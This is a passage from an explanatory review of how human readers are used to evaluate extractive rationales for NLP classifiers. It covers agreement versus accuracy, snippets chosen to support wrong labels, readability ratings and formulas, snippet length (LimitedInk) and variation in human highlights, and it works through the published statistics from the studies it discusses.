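With the joint explainer's words and M = 0.90, people and the model both misclassified (0.9675 + 1 − 0.8925 − 0.90) / 2, or 8.75%, of all reviews. Since the model got 10% wrong, people repeated about 87% of its mistakes. This percentage rises with M. With the attention words, the same calculation gives only 55% to 57%, not far from the 50% expected from random guessing.

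The joint explainer made people much better at identifying what the model had decided, but hardly any better at identifying whether the reviewer liked the film. When the model was wrong, the explainer's words nearly always led people to the same wrong answer. The attention words would be more useful for checking the model's work.

On SNLI, the machine reader matched the model 93.5% of the time when given the joint explainer's words, but people did so only 58% of the time, which was worse than with either simpler method. People marked themselves unsure on 65% of these items, compared with 12% for the joint explainer's words on IMDB. Their 58% was also lower than the roughly 74% reached by a machine reader that saw the hypothesis alone.

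A further experiment by Treviso and Martins suggests why. They varied how often the explainer received the model's prediction. When it never did, the machine reader's agreement on SNLI was 80.7%. This rose to 93.4% when the explainer received the prediction 20% of the time, and to 97.5% when it always did. The machine reader's accuracy against the true labels rose much less, from 72.4% to 77.2%, and then stayed there. The explainer and the machine reader had probably learned to use the choice of premise words as a signal for the prediction, with the words' ordinary English meanings being of little help.

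Treviso and Martins had also looked for trivial codes automatically, by measuring the entropy of the selected words, which is low when an explainer keeps choosing the same few. A comma-and-full-stop code would have very low entropy. On IMDB, the joint explainer scored 6.05, well below the 9 to 11 of the other methods, because it kept choosing common words of praise and blame. On SNLI it scored 9.81, as high as nearly any other method. The entropy check therefore gave reason to suspect the IMDB words, which people understood, but missed the problem with the SNLI words, which only the test with human readers revealed.

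Each task had only two readers, and colleagues took part, according to the paper's acknowledgements, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people. But a 35-point gap between people and the machine is hard to attribute to the choice of readers.

### Snippets for the wrong answer

A snippet can pass the human test and still misrepresent the document. Many reviews contain both praise and complaints, so an extractor could find a readable snippet for either label.

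Chang and colleagues built a system that does this deliberately. Given any review, it selects one snippet to support "positive" and another to support "negative". To learn what supports "positive", one network selects text from positive reviews, and a second selects text from negative reviews that is meant to look the same. A third network tries to tell the two apart. Selecting a comma doesn't help the first network, because the second can select one too. The first does best by selecting words that are common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones. Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which words occur independently of one another, and argue that it protects the system against degeneration.

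Mechanical Turk workers classified snippets from 100 reviews in each dataset. The beer and hotel reviews have separate ratings for aspects such as a beer's appearance or a hotel's service, and the snippets made up about 10% of the text. Workers saw one snippet, with the rest of the review blocked out, and had to guess both the aspect and whether its rating was positive or negative. The instructions included a warning that the blocking might be a trick, such as hiding the "not" in "This is not bad".

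The table gives the share of readers who chose the sentiment the snippet was meant to support, whether or not they identified the aspect. Guessing would give 50%.

| Aspect | Snippet for the true label | Snippet for the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 85% | 68% |
| Beer: aroma | 81% | 59% |
| Beer: palate | 85% | 69% |
| Hotel: location | 83% | 53% |
| Hotel: service | 93% | 56% |
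| Hotel: cleanliness | 96% | 62% |

Snippets for the true label were more convincing in every case, so the reviews limited what the system could make readers believe. But for appearance and palate, more than two-thirds of readers accepted the opposite of the true label, despite the warning. The 53% and 56% for hotels are too close to guessing to be evidence that the snippets persuaded readers of the wrong answer. They do show that the choice of snippet could leave readers unable to tell a good hotel from a bad one.

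Some of the misleading snippets were about the wrong aspect. In one review that was positive about a beer's appearance, the system supported "negative" with "really light body like water", which is about how the beer feels in the mouth. For hotel cleanliness, only 13% of readers of the opposite-label snippets identified the right aspect. The stricter score requires both the intended sentiment and the right aspect, and guessing would give about 17%. On this score, the opposite-label snippets succeeded 43% of the time for palate and 41% for appearance and location, but only 8% for cleanliness. So the system could often find genuine evidence for the wrong label, though not for every aspect.

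This affects the two scores differently. A model could label a beer's palate by tossing a coin and then show a snippet that supports whichever label came up. Half of its snippets would support the true label and persuade 85% of readers. The other half would support the opposite label and persuade 69%, leaving 31% who choose the true label. Agreement with the model would be 77%, the average of 85% and 69%, while human accuracy would be 58%, the average of 85% and 31%. The model would get a respectable agreement score despite choosing labels at random, because agreement counts every reader who chooses the model's label, whether or not that label is correct.

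Readers can classify accurately only if the snippets favour the true label. But a high score doesn't mean that the review as a whole pointed clearly in one direction. The extractor processes the full text and may in effect settle on a label before it selects a snippet, so that the reader sees only the evidence for that label. The reader's success then depends on how the extractor weighed the praise against the complaints, which the reader can't see. If the same review also yields a convincing snippet for the other label, the reader's confidence is weak evidence of how strongly the full review supported the first. One way to check is to show the two snippets to different readers, as Chang and colleagues did.

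A newer study suggests that people are open to one-sided arguments even when they can judge the matter for themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer by saying that a bedroom is quiet and private, and against it by saying that many people share theirs.

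People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with five ratings per answer in each condition. The questions came from two collections, one on social situations and one on general knowledge. Compared with the team's earlier ratings without arguments, an argument in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on the social questions and 0.45 on the general knowledge questions. An argument against lowered the average rating of correct answers by 1.39 and 1.08 points, respectively. On the social questions, people rated wrong answers with an argument in favour slightly higher than correct answers with an argument against (2.81 versus 2.72).

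Arguments in favour of correct answers lowered the ratings of those answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people suspect that it isn't so obvious. When people saw arguments for and against an answer, the ratings of correct answers fell by 0.75 and 0.65, while those of wrong answers hardly changed. The opposing argument therefore removed most of the boost that a supporting argument alone had given to wrong answers.

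These arguments were free text, and an extractor has less freedom because it can't add a claim that the document doesn't contain. But Palta's readers could check the arguments against their own experience, while someone reading a snippet from an unfamiliar review has nothing to check it against.

### When readers fail

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because it has several possible causes. If the score is human accuracy, the first thing to check is whether the model's prediction was right. When a snippet supports a wrong prediction, a reader who chooses the wrong label may have understood the snippet.

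Readers may disagree with the model because the snippet is poor, which is the likely explanation for the gradient words on IMDB. The same two people, reading five words from each review, agreed with the model 73.5% of the time with gradient words and 89.25% with attention words. They also agreed with each other less often with gradient words, on 76% of reviews compared with 91%. Generally careless readers would have done badly with both kinds of words.

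The task may be too hard, in which case people should also struggle with the full document. On MultiRC, they do much better with it. Some documents are ambiguous even when read in full, and researchers can't identify them without showing people the full text.

Careless readers are a particular worry when researchers tell people to guess if they are unsure, as Liang and colleagues and Chang and colleagues did. A forced guess looks the same as a real judgement, or as a random click from someone who hasn't read the snippet. The "unsure" box that Treviso and Martins provided helps to separate uncertainty from error.

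Finally, the snippet may contain a cue that only a model can use. The sign of this is that a trained machine reader succeeds where people fail, as with the joint explainer on SNLI. The machine reader got 93.5% from words that two people did poorly with, so the words did carry a signal. The same two people did much better on SNLI with attention words, so neither carelessness nor the task itself is a good explanation for their failure.

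A gap between people and machines isn't always evidence of a code, though. Treviso and Martins also tested a version of the Lei model that selected about 39 words per IMDB review. The machine reader matched that model 93.5% of the time, while people matched it 79% of the time. A linear classifier can add up the weights of 39 shuffled words, but a person who sees "excellent", "bland", "badly" and "nice" together has to guess which of them the reviewer meant most.

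The cue may also be real but unfamiliar to the reader, like the hospital's name in the radiology example. Liang and colleagues similarly note of their own study that people may not understand the features a model relies on, and that the purpose is to explain the model. A reader's failure to classify the snippet then depends as much on the reader's background as on the snippet.

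## What does a readability rating measure?

Jain and colleagues asked readers, "How easy is the passage to read and understand?" The answers ran from "very difficult" to "very easy". A reader might find a snippet difficult because the words don't form sentences, because the words are hard, or because it isn't clear what the sentences are about. A reader might also rate a readable snippet as difficult because no label comes to mind and the task feels difficult.

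These can come apart, as four snippets show. The first is from the lighthouse review and the others are also invented.

| Snippet | Grammatical? | Easy words? | Clear content? | Obvious label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two brothers inherit a lighthouse and argue about whether to sell it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| superb … loved … superb | No | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| A meretricious farrago, lugubriously acted | Yes | No | To some | To some |
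| He does it to her again, and this time she lets him | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A reader could reasonably give "superb … loved … superb" a 1 or a 5, depending on what they think they are rating.

### What the ratings followed

Here are the average ratings for film reviews, with the share of reviews that readers labelled correctly.

| What readers saw | Readability (1–5) | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
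| Lei span | 4.17 | 88% |
| FRESH span | 3.88 | 92% |
| Human highlights | 3.82 | 99% |
| Random span | 3.80 | 84% |
| FRESH scattered words | 3.63 | 87% |
| Lei scattered words | 2.90 | 84% |
| Random scattered words | 2.07 | 65% |

A readability rating mainly measures whether the words belong together, and depends little on whether they are the right words for identifying the label. Human highlights led readers to the right label much more often than random spans did, yet their readability ratings differ by only 0.02. Lei spans were rated the most readable, but readers chose the right label more often with FRESH spans and human highlights. Random words were rated 1.73 points lower than random spans.

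"Belong together" is a better description than "contiguous", because human highlights have gaps between them too. On MultiRC, where the highlights are sentences from different parts of a passage, their readability rating was 4.16, against 3.49 for random spans. Random spans can start or stop mid-sentence, which may explain the difference. But readers of the highlights could also answer the question far more often, which may have made the text feel easier.

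The FRESH scattered words fit the pattern less well. On film reviews they were rated 3.63, almost as high as a span, while random scattered words were rated 2.07. FRESH's words may have clustered into phrases, or readers may have found a list of words like "wonderful" easy to read because the label was obvious. On MultiRC, where single words are rarely enough to answer the question, FRESH's scattered words were rated 2.50 and random ones 2.39. That favours the second explanation, though FRESH's words may also have clustered less there.

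The best defense of the readability rating is that nobody meant it to measure evidence. Jain and colleagues used accuracy and confidence for that, and described the readability question as a test of which style people prefer, "beyond their ability to predict the correct label". They expected people to prefer contiguous text, and people did. Lei and colleagues had also listed coherence and sufficiency as separate requirements.

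This is a fair defence of the question, but it doesn't justify everything Jain and colleagues infer from the answers. They take the high confidence and readability to suggest that FRESH's rationales are "reasonably plausible". A readability rating of 3.88 can't support that when randomly chosen text gets 3.80. A low rating can still rule a snippet out, since an explanation that people can't read won't convince them.

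### Asking narrower questions

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, used four scales instead of one. They studied a program for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Their rationales aren't extracts: a neural network writes a sentence to justify each move, such as "I had to move back so that I do not fall off". For each of five moves, 128 participants compared the network's rationale with the best one a person had written for that move and with a random one from the collection of human-written rationales. They rated their agreement with four statements:

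- **Confidence:** the rationale makes me confident that the character can do its task.
- **Human-likeness:** it looks as if a human made it.
- **Adequate justification:** it adequately justifies the action.
- **Understandability:** it helped me understand why the agent acted as it did.

The random rationales scored worst on all four scales, even though people had written them. Random spans from film reviews scored much better on readability, probably because readers had nothing to check them against. The Frogger participants had watched the move, so they could see that a remark about a log made no sense when the frog was among the cars.

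The four scales still overlapped. Participants cited accuracy about the scene when explaining their ratings for confidence, justification and understandability. Garbled wording lowered confidence, but clear wording alone didn't ensure it. Some people took typing errors as a sign of a human author. Ratings also depended on which other rationales appeared alongside. The best human rationales scored lower beside those from a version of the network that saw the whole board than beside those from a version that saw only the frog's surroundings.

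Jain and colleagues relate their readability question to Ehsan's human-likeness and understandability scales, and their sufficiency test to Ehsan's other two scales. The match is loose, because Ehsan's participants rated their confidence in the frog, whereas Jain's readers rated their confidence in their own answers. A reader can be certain that a review is positive without trusting the classifier.

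Raters can also be asked which of two explanations is better. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) showed Mechanical Turk workers two copies of a film review and its label. Each copy had three highlighted sentences, and workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or "equal". The test covered 166 reviews that two classifiers had both labelled correctly, one trained on human rationales and the other relying on its own attention weights. The first classifier's highlights won for 43% of the reviews and the second's for 20%, with ties for 36%. In a second comparison, highlights from the attention-based classifier beat random sentences by 57% to 16%.

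Every highlight was a full sentence, so differences in grammar are unlikely to explain these results. One sentence the attention classifier chose began "soon the three guys are dealing dope to raise funds". It would probably rate well for readability, but it only summarizes the plot and gives no verdict. Asking people directly whether a highlight supports the classification can reveal this.

But the workers already knew the label, so their choices don't show whether they could have worked it out from the highlights. The question also favours one-sided evidence. Among reviews that both classifiers got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the classifier trained on human rationales tended to highlight support for the wrong label, while the attention classifier more often highlighted support for the correct one. Workers who had to choose the best support for the prediction would presumably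 have preferred the highlights from the classifier trained on human rationales.

### Why formulas fail on fragments

Readability formulas need no readers at all. A common one, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the years of American schooling a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two averages with different weights, and a higher score means easier text.

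"Her scenes are funny, tense and beautifully shot" has eight words and twelve syllables, which gives a grade of 5.2. "Shot beautifully and tense, funny are scenes her" also gets 5.2, because the formula does not depend on word order. The scattered snippet from the same review ("drags … script … care …" and so on) has eight words and thirteen syllables. Its grade is 6.7 if it counts as one sentence, but if each word counts as its own sentence, it gets 4.0, a lower (easier) grade than the fluent phrase.

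The problem gets worse with longer snippets. Picking tokens at random keeps about the same share of the full stops as of the words, so average sentence length and average word length stay roughly the same. The formula would therefore give random scattered words about the same grade as a random span, although readers rated them 1.73 points apart. If an extractor kept 240 words but no punctuation, the formula would treat them as one sentence and add 94 grades for its length.

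In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) produced a similar effect on purpose by inserting a full stop at a random place in every sentence of a text-simplification system's output. The grade level fell from 5.0 to 1.4, which would count as a large improvement. They point out that the formula comes from tests of 531 Navy personnel on passages from training manuals, which people had written with few errors. Sentence length is a reasonable sign of difficulty in such text, but not in text that has been cut into fragments.

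The formulas aren't very good at predicting ratings of ordinary prose either. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight of them with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation was 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.29 for Flesch Reading Ease, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The best formula, which counts unfamiliar words, reached 0.37. Five language models did better, at 0.45 to 0.56.

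A better formula score also doesn't mean that readers learn more. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021), in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, took sentences extracted from fact-checking articles and used software to edit and paraphrase them. On health claims, the average Flesch score rose from 49 to 61. But across two datasets, people who judged claims from the explanations matched the original label 67 times out of 120 with the raw extracts and 60 times with the edited versions. The study was small, so the difference isn't evidence that editing did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Editing could also change the meaning. One extract said there was no evidence that the men detained by police had committed a crime. The edited version said there was no evidence that the campers and hikers, who were the supposed victims, had committed a crime.

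### Reading times and comprehension questions

In 1948 Rudolf Flesch wrote that children's answers to test questions, the basis of his own readability formula, were not the best criterion, and that data on how easily adults read would be far better. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, collected such data from 638 adults, who read news paragraphs either in the original or in a version that language teachers had simplified. An eye tracker recorded how long readers looked at each word, which words they skipped and how often they went back. Simplification reduced reading time by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for other readers. Readability formulas, commercial scoring systems and recent language models all predicted these reductions poorly. Simple properties of the words, such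 as length and predictability in context, predicted them better.

Reading time is a useful check on ratings because it doesn't depend on how people interpret "easy". Snippet studies could measure it with an ordinary timer, but if the text and the questions share a screen, the time includes deciding on a label. A comprehension question such as "What did the reviewer like?" would test something different, because a reader who had seen only "superb … loved … superb" could label the review at once but couldn't say what the reviewer liked.

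### Levels that readers didn't notice

Ratings would be more useful if people could also detect differences smaller than the one between sentences and loose words. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024), in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, give some reason for doubt. They asked language models to decide whether social media posts were hateful and to explain each decision in three sentences, at one of four levels: sixth grade, middle school, high school or college. Five people with a background in computational linguistics or machine learning then judged the level of each of 200 explanations.

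The five people identified the requested level 23.7% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four levels. Their agreement with each other was also very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), although this figure also covers their judgements of coherence and informativeness. They agreed with the model's label 78.3% of the time after reading its explanation.

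The readers weren't entirely to blame, because the levels differed less on readability formulas than the instructions called for, and many of the explanations may have been about equally hard. Assigning a school grade is also an odder task than saying whether a text is easy. Still, the result is a reason not to make much of a difference of a few tenths of a point between two kinds of fluent snippet.

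### Does easy text make people too confident?

Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe what is easy to process. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements in black or yellow on white. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the yellow ones true at about the chance rate. Wording can matter too. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists a study in which people judged aphorisms more accurate if they rhymed. But Unkelbach reversed the effect by first training people on statements where the hard-to-read ones tended to be true.

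These experiments are about whether a statement is true, not about how sure people are of a label, so they only suggest that fluent snippets could inflate confidence. The MultiRC results give more direct evidence.

| What readers saw | Readability (1–5) | Confidence (1–4) | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 4.16 | 3.50 | 87% |
| FRESH span | 3.68 | 2.78 | 69% |
| Lei span | 3.63 | 2.90 | 57% |
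| Random span | 3.49 | 2.85 | 65% |
| FRESH scattered words | 2.50 | 2.60 | 65% |
| Random scattered words | 2.39 | 2.56 | 58% |
| Lei scattered words | 2.19 | 2.45 | 66% |

Readers were most confident with the human highlights, which they also classified most accurately, so their confidence isn't meaningless. But in the other six rows, every kind of span produced more confidence than any kind of scattered text, regardless of accuracy. For example, readers were more confident with Lei spans (57% correct) than with Lei scattered words (66% correct). Across those six averages, confidence has a correlation of 0.96 with readability and −0.15 with accuracy. There are too few averages, and the accuracies are too close together, for the exact correlations to mean much, but the difference between them is large.

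Readers' confidence could have influenced their readability ratings, or the reverse. The MultiRC screen asked for the label first, then confidence, then readability, so a reader who had just admitted to guessing might well call the passage difficult. Or fluent text might have made readers more confident than they should have been. Because all three questions were on one screen, there is no way to tell which happened.

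Asking about readability and classification on separate screens would help, and using separate readers for each would help more. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition for text-generating systems whose organisers collected ratings of naturalness and quality separately to reduce the correlation between them. Raters judging naturalness didn't see the information that the text was supposed to convey. In a snippet study, one group could rate readability without having to choose a label, while another chose labels and stated confidence. Confidence would also be easier to compare with accuracy if readers gave it as a percentage. Antes and colleagues used a scale that began at 50%, marked as a guess. If readers say on average that they are 80% sure but are right 57% of the time, they are overconfident, whereas an average of 2.90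 out of 4 can't be compared with accuracy this way.

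## How much text should readers see, and what should it be compared with?

Jain and colleagues showed readers 30% of each film review because human annotators had marked about that much as evidence. The designers of many extractors aim for shorter snippets, assuming they are easier to understand, and accept some loss of predictive accuracy in return. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* by giving people snippets of five lengths.

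### From a tenth of a review to half of it

They needed an extractor whose output length they could set, so they built one, LimitedInk. As in the Lei model, the extractor and predictor train together. But LimitedInk picks a set of k words as a group, instead of deciding on each word separately, and its training adds two penalties to the prediction error:

λ₁ Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| + λ₂ ‖sort(m) − m̂‖

Here m is the mask, and the λ₁ term penalises gaps, as in the Lei model. The λ₂ term controls length. It sorts the mask so that all the zeros come first, then counts the differences from m̂, a reference with exactly k ones at the end. For a ten-word text with k = 3, the reference is 0000000111. A mask that selects five words sorts to 0000011111, which differs in two places and adds a penalty of 2λ₂. A mask that selects one word gets the same penalty, so selecting fewer than k words does not reduce this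 term.

Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each snippet length, from 10% to 50% of the text. They then drew 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly from the Movies test set, which Jain and colleagues had also used. Human accuracy therefore equals agreement with the model, and the results don't cover snippets that support a wrong prediction.

The random snippets used for comparison had the same number of words as LimitedInk's and were broken into as many pieces as LimitedInk's had on average. Ellipses of random length filled the gaps, so readers couldn't work out how long the review was.

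The readers were Mechanical Turk workers, who guessed the sentiment of the full review and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each assignment held five reviews, one at each length, and a rotation among groups of workers kept anyone from seeing the same review twice. The 110 workers completed 1,169 assignments, giving 5,845 answers.

The instructions used a review of the film *Trees Lounge* to show how much a reader's confidence should depend on which part of the review they see. A snippet containing "i liked this movie alot" justified high confidence. One containing "it's obvious he a loser" did not, because the phrase describes a character. Readers shown a snippet containing "now he tries his hand at writing" could only guess.

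The table gives the share of negative and positive reviews that readers labelled correctly. The averages weight the two classes equally.

| Text shown | LimitedInk: negative | LimitedInk: positive | LimitedInk: average | Random: negative | Random: positive | Random: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 58% | 57% | 57% | 70% | 63.5% |
| 20% | 61% | 77% | 69% | 60% | 74% | 67% |
| 30% | 76% | 78% | 77% | 61% | 78% | 69.5% |
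| 40% | 76% | 85% | 80.5% | 63% | 79% | 71% |
| 50% | 78% | 84% | 81% | 63% | 84% | 73.5% |

Readers' accuracy with LimitedInk's snippets rose by 12 percentage points when the snippet grew from 10% to 20% of the text, by 8 points from 20% to 30%, by 3.5 points from 30% to 40%, and by almost nothing from 40% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the information people need starts to saturate at around 40%. However, the curve might already be flat at 30%, because each average rests on about 585 answers and the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring lengths is about 2.5 points.

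When readers saw 30% or more of a review, nearly all of LimitedInk's advantage over random text came from negative reviews. Readers were 13 to 15 points better at recognising negative reviews from LimitedInk's selections than from random text, but no better at recognising positive ones at 30% and 50%. Readers shown a random half of a negative review failed to call it negative 37% of the time. Negative reviews often contain some praise, so a selection that ignores the reviewer's verdict can easily mislead readers.

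### Are the shortest snippets no better than random text?

The result that gave the paper its title is the one at 10%. Shen and colleagues report an accuracy of 61% for LimitedInk and 63% for random text, and conclude that the shortest rationales are not the best for human understanding. With about 585 answers on each side, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 585 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 585) ≈ 0.03

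The gap of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 in favour of random text to 0.04 in favour of LimitedInk, and this range should be a little wider because several people judged each snippet. So there is no evidence that either was better.

The reported significant difference (p = 0.02) is in which labels readers chose, not in how often they were right. It compares average labels, with "positive" coded as 1 and "negative" as 2. The averages were 1.24 for LimitedInk and 1.32 for random text. Two groups of readers could have the same average label and very different accuracies, or the reverse.

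The test also seems to include answers that were neither positive nor negative. The screen offered a third option, "It's an Empty Input", for blank snippets.

 The published figures make it possible to estimate how often readers used it. If the only answers were 1 and 2, an average of 1.24 would go with a standard deviation of 0.43, but the paper reports 0.71. Suppose that "empty" counted as 0, and let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the three answers. Then

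- p₁ + 2p₂ = 1.24
- p₁ + 4p₂ = 1.24² + 0.71² = 2.04

which gives p₂ = 0.40, p₁ = 0.44 and p₀ = 0.16. The same calculation for random text gives p₀ = 0.04. So about 16% of the answers to LimitedInk's shortest snippets were probably "empty", against 4% for random text. The published precision figures for the two classes lead to nearly the same estimates.

This changes how the 10% row of the table should be read, because its 57% and 63.5% count every "empty" answer as a mistake. (The 61% in the paper's text is hard to reconcile with class accuracies of 56% and 58%.) Among readers who chose a label, about 68% were right with LimitedInk and 66% with random text. If the readers who answered "empty" had guessed at random instead, accuracy would have been about 65% with both kinds of snippet.

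The 10% LimitedInk model may therefore have had a fault of its own, such as sometimes selecting nothing readable. Jain and colleagues found that two other jointly trained models tended to select either the complete text or none of it. Each length also had its own model, so the 10% snippets weren't just shortened versions of the 20% ones. Ranking the words once and then showing readers the top 10%, 20% and so on would separate the effect of length from the quality of each model.

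### Why a few words were enough in other studies

A tenth of an average Movies review is about 73 words. Readers in the study by Treviso and Martins were right about 88% of the time after seeing five words, and those in Chen and colleagues' study did well with ten, so too few words can't be what held Shen's readers back.

The choice of words is a better explanation. Treviso and Martins also showed people all the words that some attention-based models selected, and then only the top five. Cutting the average from 27 words to five changed human accuracy from 84% to 85.75% for one model, and cutting it from 13 to five changed it from 86.75% to 87.5% for another. By contrast, readers were only 75% accurate with 39 words from a version of the Lei model. On film reviews, readers did as well with a few strong opinion words as with a longer list that included weaker ones.

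At the 50% setting, LimitedInk's selections included 50% of the words that human annotators had highlighted as evidence, which is what one would expect from picking half of the words at random. The dataset probably matters too, because the reviews used by Chen and colleagues are about a third as long as a Movies review and have less room for plot summary and mixed opinions.

Very short snippets can fail with readers. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), researchers removed words for as long as the model kept its prediction, often leaving only one or two. People's accuracy fell sharply on these remnants, and they didn't prefer them to text with words deleted at random. The shortest text that preserves a model's prediction needn't mean anything to a person. But brevity alone isn't the problem, since the joint explainer built by Treviso and Martins used fewer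 than three words per film review and did very well with readers.

The other apparent conflict is with FRESH. Readers were 92% accurate with FRESH's 30% spans but only 77% accurate with LimitedInk's 30% snippets, although the reviews came from the same collection. The gap was almost as large for random text of the same length, which involves no extractor. Readers were 84% accurate with it in the FRESH study and 69.5% accurate in the LimitedInk study. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the two teams ran their studies.

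One cause of the gap is how answers were scored. Jain and colleagues took the majority label of three workers, while Shen's figures appear to describe individual answers. If readers' mistakes were independent, taking a majority of three would raise Shen's 77% to 87% and 69.5% to 78%. The gain would be smaller if readers tended to make the same mistakes, but it could still account for much of the gap.

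The studies also displayed random text differently. Jain's random spans were unbroken, while Shen's random text came in pieces. Jain's readers scored 65% with random scattered words, so pieces of intermediate length should produce a score of roughly 65% to 84%. The readers may also have differed in effort, since Shen's workers earned 20 cents for five reviews and Jain's earned 24 cents for what was probably a single snippet.

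Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, which should have made the task easier, so the scoring target doesn't explain the gap.

FRESH and LimitedInk have similar leads over random text from their own studies. At 30% of the text, FRESH spans beat random spans by 8 points and LimitedInk beat its random text by 7.5. Raw accuracies from different studies are a poor guide to which extractor is better.

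The right length also depends on the task. On SNLI, where readers judge how two sentences relate, Treviso and Martins found that cutting the selected premise words from 13 to 4 lowered human accuracy from 87% to 80.5%. A word like "superb" can convey sentiment on its own, but "dog" gives readers little evidence about whether one sentence contradicts another.

### What each comparison isolates

An accuracy of 77% means little until one knows what readers would have scored with something else. Each comparison condition answers a different question.

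| Comparison | What readers see | What the difference from the rationale measures |
|---|---|---|
| No text | Only the label options, and any question | Everything the snippet adds to guessing |
| Random words | The same number of scattered words | The choice of words, plus fluency if the rationale is unbroken |
| Random span | An unbroken passage of the same length | The choice of passage |
| Another extractor | A snippet of the same length and form | Which method chooses better |
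| Human highlights | Whatever annotators marked | The distance from one person's idea of the evidence |
| Full text | The whole document | What readers lose through the cut |

A study of film reviews can usually do without a no-text condition. If half the reviews are positive, answers that ignore the text will be right 50% of the time on average, even if people tend to guess "positive". But the condition is essential when readers always see part of the input. In the SNLI experiments, a machine reader given only the second sentence matched the model about 74% of the time. Adding four random words from the first sentence raised this to 76%, and adding the four words with the most attention instead raised it to 79%. Without the 74% figure for comparison, 79% would look like a success for the selected words.

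Random words are the easiest baseline to beat because they are worse in both fluency and content. On Movies, FRESH spans beat random scattered words by 27 points, and random spans beat scattered words by 19. So most of FRESH's lead comes from keeping words together, and the other 8 points come from choosing the right passage.

Comparing scattered words with scattered words avoids this problem but can still make an extractor look better than it is. For readers, the scattered words FRESH picked from anywhere in a review beat random scattered words by 22 points but beat a random span by only 3.

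Random spans do well in long reviews because opinions recur. If a review contains eight independently scattered pieces of evidence, the chance that a span misses all of them is only about 6% when it covers 30% of the review, 17% when it covers 20%, and 43% when it covers 10%. With only two pieces, the chance is 49% even at 30% coverage. An extractor therefore can't improve much on random text when the review is long and the length limit is generous. This makes LimitedInk's failure to beat random text at 10% more disappointing than a similar failure at 50% would have been.

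Neither scattered words nor a single span is a fair match for a rationale made of several phrases. Shen and colleagues therefore matched the number of pieces as well as the number of words. But they matched the number of pieces only on average, so a review with three long extracts could have a random counterpart with many short ones. A closer match would keep each rationale's exact pattern of pieces and gaps and move it to a random position in the same review.

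Comparing extractors helps in choosing a method, but one extractor can beat another even when neither does better than random text. The snippets being compared also need to be the same length. Extra text can help readers, but it can also bury good evidence among weaker words, as may have happened with the 39-word snippets.

A full-text condition shows whether readers can do the task. Shen and colleagues didn't include one, so the plateau at 81% is hard to interpret. Zaidan's annotators matched the true label for 92% to 97% of full reviews from the same collection. Shen's readers might have reached that level if they had seen the other half of the text, which would mean that 40% of the text is not enough. Or they might have stayed near 81% because they were working quickly for low pay.

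### Human highlights depend on how people mark them

People highlight different things depending on how researchers ask, so human highlights may not be a fixed upper limit for an extractor, even though readers were 99% accurate with them on Movies. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) varied the instructions and interface given to 332 people, who labeled the same ten film reviews and marked the words that supported their labels.

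The wording of the instructions had little effect on how much text participants marked. Some had to mark "the most important" words and phrases, others had to mark "ALL" of them, and others had a target of 10% to 20% of the text. Across six versions, the typical participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

The interface mattered much more than the wording of the instructions. With the same instructions, participants who could drag the mouse across a phrase marked a median of 14.2% of the words, while those who had to click each word marked 5.7%. A third group, who also had to click but were asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases", marked 4.5%.

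The kind of text people marked changed along with the amount. In a review that called a film the "worst movie I have seen", all 18 people in each of these three groups marked "worst". Nine of those who could drag marked the whole phrase, as did three of those who had to click and one of those asked only for words. Adjectives made up 17% of the marked words in the dragging group and 37% in the words-only group. The dragging group's highlights would probably look like readable phrases, and the words-only group's like a list of adjectives.

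*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes deliberately varied instructions for annotators. Some ask for important "words" and others for important "parts", and some include examples meant to encourage workers to mark complete phrases.

Individuals also differed a lot under identical conditions. In one group, a quarter of the participants marked less than 8.8% of the text and another quarter marked more than 18.2%. Sullivan and colleagues found that people agreed closely on the reviews' labels (Krippendorff's alpha was 1 for six reviews and at least 0.8 for the other four) but much less on which words to highlight (alpha was only about 0.3).

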